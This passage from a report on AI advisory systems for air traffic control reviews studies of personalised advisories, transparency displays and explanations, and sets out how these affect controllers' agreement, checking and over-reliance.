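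The follow-up also tested whether controllers distrust advice because it comes from a machine. Five experienced controllers saw advisories labelled as coming from either another controller or automation. They accepted 19 of the 20, and two said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, so the test could hardly reveal a bias. In a questionnaire, participants rated the supposedly human solutions as more like their own, although the two sets were identical. The sample was small, but this hints that how much an advisory seems like a controller's own solution depends partly on its label.

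Westin and colleagues think inconsistency could explain the rejections in MUFASA. They also acknowledge that the first study may have defined each controller's style wrongly, by copying particular turns instead of the plan behind them.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

In 2022, a second European project, MAHALO, replaced the recordings with models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe trials with 34 controllers. The analysis covers 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because the data from the other two were faulty. These controllers were far more experienced than those in MUFASA, averaging 21.3 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

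Each controller first solved 36 conflicts, made up of six scenes repeated six times. The researchers then prepared group, personal and optimised advisories.

A neural network produced the group advisories. It learned from diagrams of the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, with those that would lead to a conflict shown in red. It matched each diagram to one of 16 ranges of heading change, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions, and the Swedish version from 1,296, including the Italian ones.

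The researchers had planned to train a separate network on each controller to produce the personal advisories, but each controller's solutions were too few for a network to learn from reliably. Instead, they based the personal advisories on patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict.

The optimised advisories did not use the controllers' solutions. They came from a method that models each aircraft as attracted to its destination and repelled by other aircraft. A program that learned by trial and error adjusted how far ahead the method looked and its target separation, to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

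Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and advised a heading for each conflict. They saw two of the conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of model and transparency. At the lowest level of transparency, the display showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings. The highest level also included an explanation of the solution in words, with the intended distance between the aircraft.

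The controllers could accept the advisory or nudge the heading by a few degrees. They could also adjust it by turning the same aircraft the other way, or change it to a climb or descent. Only those in Sweden could reject it and give an instruction to the other aircraft. These options are more informative than a yes or no, because a controller who nudges a turn from 15 degrees to 20 accepts the plan and disagrees only about the margin.

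| Conflict | Separation that the optimised advisory aimed for | Controllers' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68-degree crossing | 6.6 miles | Higher for optimised advisories than for personal or group ones |
| Italy, 134-degree crossing | 7.7 miles | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, 68-degree crossing | 10.7 miles | Higher for personal and optimised advisories than for group ones |
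| Sweden, 134-degree crossing | 10.5 miles | Higher for personal and group advisories than for optimised ones |

The optimised advisories did best in the 68-degree Italian conflict. Controllers changed the separation these advisories would have produced by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advisories. They also rated the optimised advisories as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advisories, which were meant to copy those solutions. In the 134-degree Swedish conflict, the optimised advisories did worst. Controllers generally accepted the personal and group advisories unchanged but often adjusted the optimised ones.

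Transparency had no main effect on any measure, so extra information made no consistent difference across the three kinds of advisory. In the 134-degree Italian conflict, the extra information raised agreement with the group advisories and lowered agreement with the personal and optimised ones.

### The separation that controllers prefer

Westin and colleagues attribute much of this to the separation each controller prefers. Controllers add their own margin to the required minimum, and in the first session these margins tended to fall into two clusters. The optimised advisories also differed between the countries. In Italy they came 20 seconds into the scene and aimed for a fairly tight separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, while in Sweden they came more than a minute later and aimed for over 10 miles.

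To test the idea, the researchers split the controllers in each country in half by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advisory. The closer half mostly responded better. In the 134-degree Italian conflict, when the display gave the full explanation, the typical controller in the closer half kept the advised separation, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles.

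This would also explain why transparency sometimes lowered agreement. A controller who usually leaves 8 miles may accept a line on the screen without noticing that it leads to 10.5 miles, but will notice once the text gives the figure. Lower agreement can therefore mean that the information is useful. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should use transparency to help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, and should not expect it to make them agree.

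The explanation is plausible but needs a new test, because the researchers divided the controllers after seeing the pattern in their data. They compared the halves on seven measures, in four conflicts, at three levels of transparency, for 84 comparisons in all. If the halves did not differ, about four comparisons would reach the usual 5% level of significance by chance. Eleven reached it, and ten favored the closer half. That is more than expected by chance, although the measures overlap and so aren't independent evidence.

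MAHALO is a weaker test of personal advice, because six solutions are very few to infer someone's style from. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, the direction or the separation. Personal advisories may have done poorly in Italy because controllers don't want their own solutions back, or only because the advisories copied those solutions badly.

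Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines. They recommend personalising the preferred separation, which fits the evidence. They also say that matching advice to a group's preferences adds no benefit. That claim is too strong, because in the 134-degree Swedish conflict, controllers agreed with the group advisories more than with the optimised ones.

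### Later attempts to copy controllers

Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, trained models on eight controllers working with simulated traffic near Singapore. The models covered the whole manoeuvre, including the return to the original route. Even with some noise added to the data, they were right more than 92% of the time about which aircraft a controller would turn, and their predicted headings were off by an average of less than 5.3 degrees. That is a good imitation, but for aircraft B, an error of 5 degrees can be the difference between passing A at 11 miles and passing it at 3.3.

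Two of the controllers then chose between their own earlier solution, the model's copy of their style and the other controller's solution for 100 conflicts. The more experienced controller chose only their own solution, the copy or both in 85 cases. The less experienced one did so in 68 cases and chose the colleague's solution in the other 32. In those 32, the colleague's solution sent the aircraft the same way but less far off its route. If the advice had always matched the less experienced controller's habits, they would have had no chance to learn from a better solution.

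In another test, six controllers ranked three solutions to each conflict: the model's imitation of controllers, one that minimised travel time, and a compromise. Across 114 rankings, the imitation came first 70 times (61.4%), the fastest solution 26 times (22.8%) and the compromise 18 times (15.8%). The controllers disliked the fastest solution because it left little separation and little room for uncertainty. The imitation seems to have followed a group's style rather than each controller's own, so the controllers may have preferred it more for its wider margin than for a familiar style.

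The compromise also shows how hard it is to put conformance into a formula. Let *T*(*m*) be the time that an aircraft takes to cross the sector with manoeuvre *m*, and *T*(*P*) the time with the imitated manoeuvre. Guleria gives each manoeuvre the score

(1 − *α*)*T*(*m*) + *α*[*T*(*m*) − *T*(*P*)],

and picks the lowest. Setting *α* to 0 should give the fastest manoeuvre, and 0.5 the compromise. But the formula simplifies to *T*(*m*) − *αT*(*P*), and *T*(*P*) is the same for every manoeuvre in a given conflict, so changing *α* cannot change which one wins. The controllers did see different solutions, so the printed formula can't be the whole method. Travel time is a poor measure of similarity in any case, since a left turn and a right turn can take equally long.

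A newer European trial, JARVIS, compares advice learned from controllers' decisions with advice based on expert judgement. Over three days, eight controllers with more than ten years' experience tried both kinds of advice and a tool that only detected conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. SESAR, the European programme for air traffic research, said at the time that it was too early to give results.

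### Whether agreement means that both are right

These studies mostly treat agreement as a success, but an operator deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how likely the shared answer is to be wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the operator made 150 errors and the AI made 100, including 30 cases where both were wrong. With only two possible answers, they agreed in those 30 cases and in the 780 that both got right, so their shared answer was wrong in 30 of 810 cases, or 3.7%, well below the operator's own error rate of 15%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right in 765 cases and wrong in 15, so their shared answer would have been wrong in 15 of 780 cases, or 1.9%.

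The general formula needs only *s*, the number of cases that both get wrong. With the same accuracies, the operator alone is wrong in 150 − *s* cases and the AI alone in 100 − *s*, which leaves 750 + *s* that both get right. The share of agreements that are wrong is then

*s* / (750 + 2*s*).

The last row of this table replaces the AI with an exact copy of the operator, which is right only 85% of the time.

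| Errors of operator and AI | Cases of agreement | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong | Operator's errors that the AI gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 780 | 15 | 1.9% | 135 |
| Some overlap, as in the example | 810 | 30 | 3.7% | 120 |
| Operator shares all of the AI's errors | 950 | 100 | 10.5% | 50 |
| AI copies the operator exactly | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | 0 |

An exact copy always agrees, so its agreement carries no information. The operator is as likely to be wrong after seeing it as before.

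A realistic personal model would probably do better than that. Suppose 100 of the operator's 150 errors come from habit, such as overestimating how fast a certain type of aircraft climbs, and 50 come from lapses of attention. A model that learned the habits but not the lapses would be right 90% of the time, matching the third row. It would catch all 50 lapses, which would be useful on a tiring shift, but it would confirm all 100 habitual errors.

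Ranking the four systems by agreement alone would put them in the wrong order, because operators would agree most with the AI that was least able to correct their mistakes. We don't know how many of a controller's errors a real personal model would share. MUFASA used only advisories that solved the conflict, and MAHALO varied conformance and transparency but not whether the advice was right.

The *Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches* warns from experience with self-driving cars that human drivers don't always demonstrate ideal behaviour, and that their demonstrations may leave out rare but critical situations, such as recovering from a mistake. Westin, Borst and Hilburn accept that conformance, the match between an advisory and the operator's own solution, has no bearing on the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin's thesis adds that a personalised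 system can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs, which makes personalisation an ethical matter as well as a technical one.

### What to personalise

The case for personalising advice is strongest when several solutions are safe and the choice between them depends largely on preference. Whether two aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other is not a matter of preference, but air traffic control often has no agreed standard for the best solution, as Westin, Borst and Hilburn point out, and the controller may then be the best judge.

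The software should therefore first predict the flight paths, detect conflicts and find the safe manoeuvres, without using any data about what this controller usually does. It should then rank the safe manoeuvres by the controller's preferences, such as which aircraft to turn, whether to change heading or level, and how much separation to leave. If the AI learned from the controller which conflicts to look for, it could learn to overlook the same ones the controller does.

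The preferred separation needs a lower limit. Suppose aircraft B would pass A at about 8 miles if it turned left by 3 degrees, and at about 11 miles if it turned by 5. A controller who dislikes long detours may reasonably prefer the smaller turn. But if B is flying at 480 knots instead of 460, the smaller turn leaves only 4.8 miles, below the minimum, while the larger one still leaves 8. The software should calculate the smallest safe margin from the uncertainty in its forecast and apply the controller's preference only above that margin.

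Cocchioni and colleagues likewise advise against making imitation the main goal. They recommend that the system look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller where appropriate, and explain any advice that goes against the controller's preference. They also want designers to check personalised advice against performance targets. Designers could do this by storing the solution the software would have proposed without personalisation and comparing the two on separation, delay and fuel over several months.

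Another of their guidelines is to show the advisory before the controller has decided what to do. This can save time on a routine conflict, but the controller may anchor on advice that already borrows from their own past solutions, which makes their agreement an even weaker check. The display shouldn't present such an advisory as a second opinion. It could instead show the result of the independent safety check, such as the predicted closest distance and when it will occur.

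Personalisation can also make teamwork between controllers harder. Westin notes that controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, and that their training deliberately makes their working styles more alike. A colleague who takes over the sector has to understand the plan at a glance. A controller's preferences should therefore shape advisories only within the unit's normal procedures, and a pending advisory should not change just because another controller takes over.

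Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest using close conformance mainly when a system is new. The advisories would match the controller's style at first and move gradually towards better solutions as trust grew. This could help with acceptance, but it carries a risk they don't discuss. Controllers who have spent months accepting advisories quickly because they resembled their own solutions may accept them just as quickly after the resemblance ends. The unit should tell controllers when the matching changes and check whether they start taking longer over advisories that differ from their usual solutions.

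## Decide when an advisory needs an explanation

Explanations take time to read. For the turn that takes aircraft B behind A, a single line with the predicted distance might be enough. With a full account of every manoeuvre the software considered, the operator could still be reading when the time to turn has passed. The designer has to decide which advisories to explain, to whom, and in how much detail.

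### What EASA asks for

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI system produces its results, at the right time and with the right amount of detail. Its 2024 concept paper divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for the person using the system, such as a controller or pilot. Development and post-operational explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who approve it, and the maintenance staff and investigators who later examine what it did. An engineer may need to know how each input affected a neural network's output, but that information would be little use to a controller with two aircraft converging. Proposed Issue 03 keeps this division, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters.

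The new guidance for operators starts at Level 1B, where the AI proposes an action. For each output that matters to a task, the company must work out what explanation the operator needs. EASA calls an explanation relevant if it helps the operator judge whether the action is appropriate. It could cover the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the system's training, the weight of each factor, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. A controller couldn't read all of this before every turn. For aircraft B, the data source may be the most useful item, because a controller who sees that the flight path data predates the pilot's last turn knows not to rely on the advisory.

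The amount of detail should depend on the operator's experience, the time available and how much the operator trusts the system. EASA expects novices and people with little trust in the system to want more detail. It recommends explaining an action in advance if it will affect the operation, for example when an AI system is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear. When time is critical, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Operators should also be able to ask for an explanation, or for more detail, when they need it. Training can also reduce the need for explanations, because an operator who knows how the system usually works can often infer its reasons.

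EASA also wants each explanation to be valid, but suggests no method for establishing that. The requirement is hard to meet because an explanation can sound reasonable without describing how the software reached its answer. A valid explanation should reduce trust when it reveals a malfunction. Regardless of any explanation, the system must warn operators of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act.

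Investigators need a recording that starts automatically, no later than the system itself. They must be able to use it to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and its exchanges with the operator, which may require voice recordings and images of the workstation. The recording should include any explanation shown on the display, because a controller who saw "11 miles" had different information from one who saw only an arrow.

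### Eight controllers and eleven reasons

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) put that question to eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. The controllers averaged 7.8 years' experience, and three were also instructors. In online sessions of 2 to 3.5 hours, they imagined managing a busy sector at peak time. An AI had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then presented 11 possible reasons for wanting an explanation, in a different random order for each controller. For each reason, they asked whether the controller would accept the AI's support and whether the controller would need an explanation.

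| Situation | How many of the eight needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | All eight |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | Seven |
| Two similar conflicts get different advisories | Six; the other two mainly afterwards |
| Learning from the AI | Six; the other two mainly afterwards |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | Four |
| Adjusting the advisory to improve it | Four |
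| Weighing the effect on another sector | Four |
| Doubting a system that is new to them | One; two more on request |
| Agreeing with the advisory | None; one on request |

The other two reasons were to check that the advisory was safe and to find out whether the AI was biased. The controllers felt a strong need for explanations in both cases. In the bias example, the AI dealt with a higher aircraft first even though a lower one was equally urgent. One controller wondered whether the higher aircraft was faster.

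All eight would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment, and seven needed no explanation for it. One said they had "already formed an impression of the explanation". The eighth wanted the option of seeing an explanation because "some scenarios are not time-critical".

In the disagreement scenario, the controller believed a turn alone would be enough. Controllers rejected the advisory more often than they accepted it, because they trusted their own skill, thought the AI's solution was worse, or worried about how long the instruction would take to transmit. They split evenly on whether they needed an explanation. "Mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation," said one, while another said an explanation could completely change their decision. Skipping the explanation saves time if the controller is right, but a controller who is wrong will reject a correct advisory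 without seeing the reason for it. The same kind of error kept the radiologists reading knee scans from matching the AI.

When the system was new to them and they doubted it, five controllers thought an explanation unnecessary. One said distrust makes any explanation "likely to be met with skepticism". Their answers run against the common argument that explanations build trust, which Fennedy and colleagues themselves go on to make. EASA expects operators with little trust to ask for more information, but most of these controllers weren't asking for an explanation. A record of how often the system had been right might do more to settle their doubts.

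Controllers were more curious when the AI treated two similar conflicts differently. One said that "the AI sees something different, I want to know why". Even an extra 20 knots can make a 3-degree turn unsafe for aircraft B, so the software might propose 3 degrees in one conflict and 5 in the other. The explanation could be as short as "B 20 knots faster". Two controllers preferred to look into such differences later. One said there was "no room for creativity" in live traffic, because an unusual solution makes a controller less predictable to colleagues.

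Controllers most wanted explanations after the traffic had gone. They wanted help reconstructing how a conflict developed and citing the relevant regulations, and one said it is hard to think clearly "during moments of shock". They also wanted the report to include their own point of view. Two said the AI could write it "in a way that protects me", which is understandable but awkward for an investigator. A text that the AI drafts afterwards to defend a decision is not evidence of why the AI gave the advisory. The unit should keep the original explanation and the recorded data separate from any report that the AI helps to write.

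Controllers wanted explanations for these tasks but didn't necessarily care about them most. When they ranked the 11 reasons by importance, they tended to put safety first and reports and supervisors last, although the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

For live traffic, the controllers asked for short explanations that they could turn on and off. One suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another wanted a one-click preview of what would happen if they accepted the advisory. Keywords would be enough, such as the headings that keep two aircraft apart. One controller preferred text and pictures to speech, which is easy to mishear. For later review, they wanted more detail, alongside a radar replay of the traffic.

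A button may also let trainees question software more freely than they would an instructor, provided that managers don't use the record of button presses to assess them. Trainees sometimes hesitate to question an instructor because "if you have a question they consider foolish, you'll still be judged".

Eight people stated these preferences about one imaginary conflict. Nobody used an AI system or had to keep real or simulated aircraft apart, so the study can't show whether explanations would improve controllers' decisions, or whether controllers would use the button under pressure. The interviews are more useful for design ideas than for estimates, because the proportions are very uncertain. Even if the eight were a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 47% to almost 100% of controllers.

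### Displays that controllers have tried

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by the European project ARTIMATION that compared three displays. Eleven professional controllers and ten students spent an hour resolving conflicts in a simple simulation. The first display, the "black box", showed only the proposed solution. The second added a heat map of the other solutions the software had explored. The third was a storyboard, with a timeline of the changes to each flight path, a less efficient alternative, and advice on what to do if the controller acted late.

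The professionals were generally less optimistic than the students that these visual explanations would improve their performance. Participants thought the extra information would be more useful for planning than for urgent decisions. Fennedy and colleagues object that the three displays may represent levels of transparency more than levels of explanation, because showing more information doesn't ensure that the controller understands it. The storyboard comes closest to an explanation, since it lets the controller compare the advisory with an alternative the software could have proposed.

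In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) look more closely at the bare solution and the heat map. Their 11 experts and 10 students match ARTIMATION's participants, so this is probably the same experiment and not independent evidence. Most of the experts were instructors at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

The software generated many sets of flight paths and scored them by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many turns they made. It then repeatedly combined and altered sets, mostly the better ones, to find improvements. On the heat map, green areas showed where an aircraft could change its path and stay more than 7 miles from the others, and red areas showed where it would come closer. A controller could see from the map how long a turn would remain safe, or why an aircraft should not turn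 the other way.

With the heat map, participants were more willing to use the tool (*p* = 0.048), and a brain-activity measure of their mental workload was lower (*p* = 0.034). The heat map did not significantly change how much they thought the tool would help their work. In interviews, students generally preferred the heat map. The experts ended up favoring the bare solution because they feared the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information.

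The evidence for these benefits is weak. Each participant used each display for a warm-up and only one test scenario. Cartocci and colleagues tested four outcomes and found two significant results, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of display accounted for under 2% of the variation in the workload measure, while differences between participants accounted for about 90%. Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to understand or that people checked it less, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

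The bare solution also gave controllers more information than the name "black box" suggests. It listed the instructions in order and showed the smallest distance between the aircraft, in yellow, or in orange if it was under 7 miles. For many turns, that distance is the main reason a controller needs. So the experts may still have wanted an explanation, but a shorter one.

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still leave out what the operator wants to know. ARTIMATION also tried explaining predictions of take-off delays, with red bars for factors that increased the delay and green bars for those that reduced it. Controllers preferred one of the three methods for calculating the bars, but Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers criticised all three for not showing why the factors mattered to their work.

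### Revealing the explanation in layers

Some operators want a single figure and others want a full explanation, and the same person's preference may change with the traffic. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, propose revealing an explanation step by step. They designed the display for a software assistant that suggests the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the single runway, for use in the control tower in Alicante, Spain.

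The design's structure comes from a psychological theory that people think of distant events in general terms and of close ones in detail. An earlier adaptation of the theory for military information systems had six levels of detail, from a summary that takes about 10 seconds to absorb to a complete record that takes more than an hour. After consulting controllers, Venditti and colleagues kept four levels and shortened the times.

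| Level | What the controller sees | Time to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | A change in the sequence and its main reason, on pointing at an aircraft | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change, on clicking | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all the changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

This arrangement lets a busy controller stop at the second level and a supervisor read the fourth. Designers can also test each explanation against its time limit. If controllers take 25 seconds to understand a "10-second" explanation, it belongs on another level. But the times are design targets, and the team had tried the layers only with simple prototypes when it published them.

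The wording at the second level needs more work because it gives the result of the calculation but not the cause. It states when an aircraft is expected to use the runway and, if two aircraft have swapped places, which one now goes first. To judge the new sequence, the controller needs to know whether, for example, an arriving aircraft has slowed down or a departing one has started its engines. "Arrival slower than expected" would take no longer to read. The software also looks for the order in which the last aircraft finishes as early as possible, so it may delay one flight to help the rest, and the delayed flight's runway time wouldn't show that reason.

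### When the operator and the AI agree

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend showing operators more information when they disagree with the system or understand it poorly, and less under time pressure, when showing only the resulting separation may be enough. They conclude that transparency isn't strictly necessary as long as the system is effective. This has some support from MAHALO, where extra information had no main effect on controllers' responses, and from the seven controllers who wanted no explanation of advisories that matched their own view.

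Skipping explanations when the operator and the AI agree can save a lot of attention. In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, they agreed on 810 and were both wrong on 30 of those. At 10 seconds each, reading all 810 explanations would take two and a quarter hours, or four and a half minutes for each shared error caught if the explanations exposed every one. Many would not. If an advisory rests on an outdated flight path, an explanation based on the same path will make the mistake look well founded.

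But without an explanation, nothing prompts the operator to check whether they and the software have made the same error. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed controllers about an advisory that matched the controllers' own assessment, and the scenario gave them no reason to suspect that both might be wrong. An operator may also agree with an advisory without knowing that the software proposed it for different reasons. Suppose the controller turns B left to pass behind A, and the software has proposed the same turn partly to avoid a third aircraft, C. If A then climbs out of the way, the controller may send B back to its original route and into C's path. A short note on the display that the turn also avoids C could prevent this.

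When the operator and the system agree, a sensible compromise is to leave out the reasoning but keep the facts the operator can check, such as the predicted closest distance and any other aircraft that affects the solution. The display should add a warning if the data are old, the system's confidence is low, or the situation lies outside the conditions it was built for. EASA's requirement to warn of unsafe operating conditions still applies when the two agree. The operator can open the full explanation with the "Why?" button.

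If the controller hasn't entered a plan, the software can't check whether the advisory matches what the controller intends. It should then show the same short line, which helps whether or not the two match.

Reviewers can look for shared errors later, when reading an explanation doesn't take attention away from live traffic. With 30 errors in 810 agreements, a random sample of 50 would have about an 85% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need evidence that neither the controller nor the software had at the time, such as the recorded tracks.

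The table below applies these choices to advisories that operators have at least a few minutes to consider. If they have only seconds, the display should give the reasons afterwards. The reading times come from the Alicante targets and need testing with the operators who will use the display. None of the studies above establishes that explanations help controllers catch wrong advisories.

| Situation | What to show | When | For how long |
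|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and AI agree | The closest distance, any other aircraft that affects the solution, and a warning if the data or conditions are doubtful | With the advisory; full reasons on request | Under 5 seconds to read; on display until the conflict is over |
| Operator and AI disagree | The result of each plan side by side, and the main reason for the AI's choice | As soon as the software detects the disagreement; supporting data on request | Under 10 seconds to read, or up to a minute with the data; on display until the operator decides |
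| AI treats two similar cases differently | The input that differs, such as B's speed | On request; a fuller comparison after the shift | Under 10 seconds during live traffic; 1 to 5 minutes afterwards |
| After the event | A replay of the traffic with the advisory, the explanation as it appeared and the operator's response | During a debriefing, report or investigation | 1 to 5 minutes for a routine review; as long as necessary for an investigation |

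## Help the operator reject a wrong advisory

Suppose the controller has told aircraft A to climb 2,000 feet, which will take it well above aircraft B. The AI then proposes turning B left by 5 degrees, and the controller sees no need for it. The software may still be using A's old level, in which case the controller should reject the turn. Or it may have detected a third aircraft, C, that the controller has missed, which would make rejecting the turn dangerous.

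An explanation helps here only if it lets the controller tell the two cases apart. "Turn B left to maintain separation" fits both, but "Conflict with C in 8 minutes" fits only the second, and the controller can check it by looking at C.

### Explanations that persuade

Early experiments seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI explains its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in the studies they compared, so people would have scored higher just by agreeing with it more often.

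They therefore ran an experiment in which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

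On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than people or the AI did alone. When the AI also explained its answer, they were right 88% of the time, and explanations gave no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without them.

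Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions, including those for the wrong options, so even the AI's wrong answers came with reasonable-sounding arguments. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing an argument for the alternative answer as well whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the AI less on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In each set of 50 reviews, the threshold flagged seven of the AI's eight errors but also 18 of its correct answers, so most of the answers it cast doubt on were correct.

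Later reviews fit this result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that adding explanations to the AI's prediction had no effect on performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that adding them produced a small gain, but studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

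### Fuller explanations and less checking

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied explanations with twelve airline pilots, who acted as ground operators and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. The pilots used a version of NASA's flight planner without adjustable weights. At the lowest level of transparency, they saw the recommended airport and basic facts such as runway length. The middle level added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%. The highest level also gave the reasons for that estimate.

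Pilots' trust was highest with the fullest explanation and lowest with none, but they checked recommendations less often when given more explanation. They looked up the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time when it came without an explanation, and 28% to 44% of the time with the fuller displays. The paper's abstract states that pilots also accepted more recommendations as transparency increased, but the effect was not significant in the paper's own test.

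When the planner rated a landing as low-risk, pilots with the fuller displays explored other airports 37% or 38% of the time, against 74% for pilots with the bare recommendation. When the risk was high, pilots explored in about three quarters of cases whatever the display. Checking less when the risk is low could be a sensible use of limited time, provided the estimates are right. But the planner always recommended the best airport it could find, so the pilots never had a worse recommendation to reject. A pilot who stops opening the weather broadcast would also miss an estimate based on old weather data.

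A percentage for the likely outcome was enough to change where pilots looked. The written reasons seem to have had little effect on checking, because pilots checked about as often with the percentage alone.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the AI's answer, which would explain why most explanations disappoint. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to see whether it crosses a wall. A highlighted sentence of praise is less useful for verifying that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may condemn the film in the next paragraph.

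Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five tasks where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern supports the account, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it isn't an independent test.

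In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) say they think people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. To test this, they ran five experiments. In the first, 340 people had to pick a maze's true exit from four, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only its answer, and half also saw its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Seeing the path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where working alone took the most effort.

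In the later experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when its explanation was easier to follow and when they earned more for correct answers. Errors in the explanations were easy to see in the mazes, though, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. An AI's reasons for advising a bad turn may contain no such visible flaw.

A little arithmetic shows how cheap a check has to be. Let *r* be the time an operator needs to solve the problem alone, *c* the time needed to check an advisory, and *q* the chance that the advisory is wrong. An operator who checks every advisory, and starts again when one fails, takes *c* + *qr* on average. This saves time only if

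*c* < (1 − *q*)*r*.

If a controller needs 40 seconds to solve a conflict and one advisory in ten is wrong, using the advisories saves time only if each check takes less than 36 seconds. A 10-second check brings the average down to 14 seconds, assuming it catches every error and the controller then solves those conflicts unaided. Accepting an advisory without checking takes almost no time, so a busy operator may well skip a slow check.

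Using an AI's explanation can take longer than doing the task without it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Working alone, the trained tutors took an average of 6.7 seconds and the others 7.2. With the AI's answer and its written reasons, they took 10.3 and 11.9 seconds. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and they increased over-reliance. Highlighting the relevant words also slowed people down, but did not increase over-reliance.

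Explanations have worked better where people could check the advice quickly. The law students who caught most of an assistant's errors in court files could open the cited page. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, experts' median error rate was five times lower when a heat map accompanied the AI's prediction. The map may have made checking quicker by showing them where to look. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

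Some of the best recent evidence comes from a trivia tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), where 23 experienced players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. For some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Even someone who always chose the right agent when either was right would have scored only 77.6%.

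One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The answer is nitrogen, element 7, because boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. Anyone who went by confidence alone would have chosen carbon, but the first agent's explanation contained correct reasoning and an arithmetic mistake that a player could find in seconds by reading it.

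Across the tournament, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, so the agents may have cited clues more often when the questions were easier.

### When several sources agree

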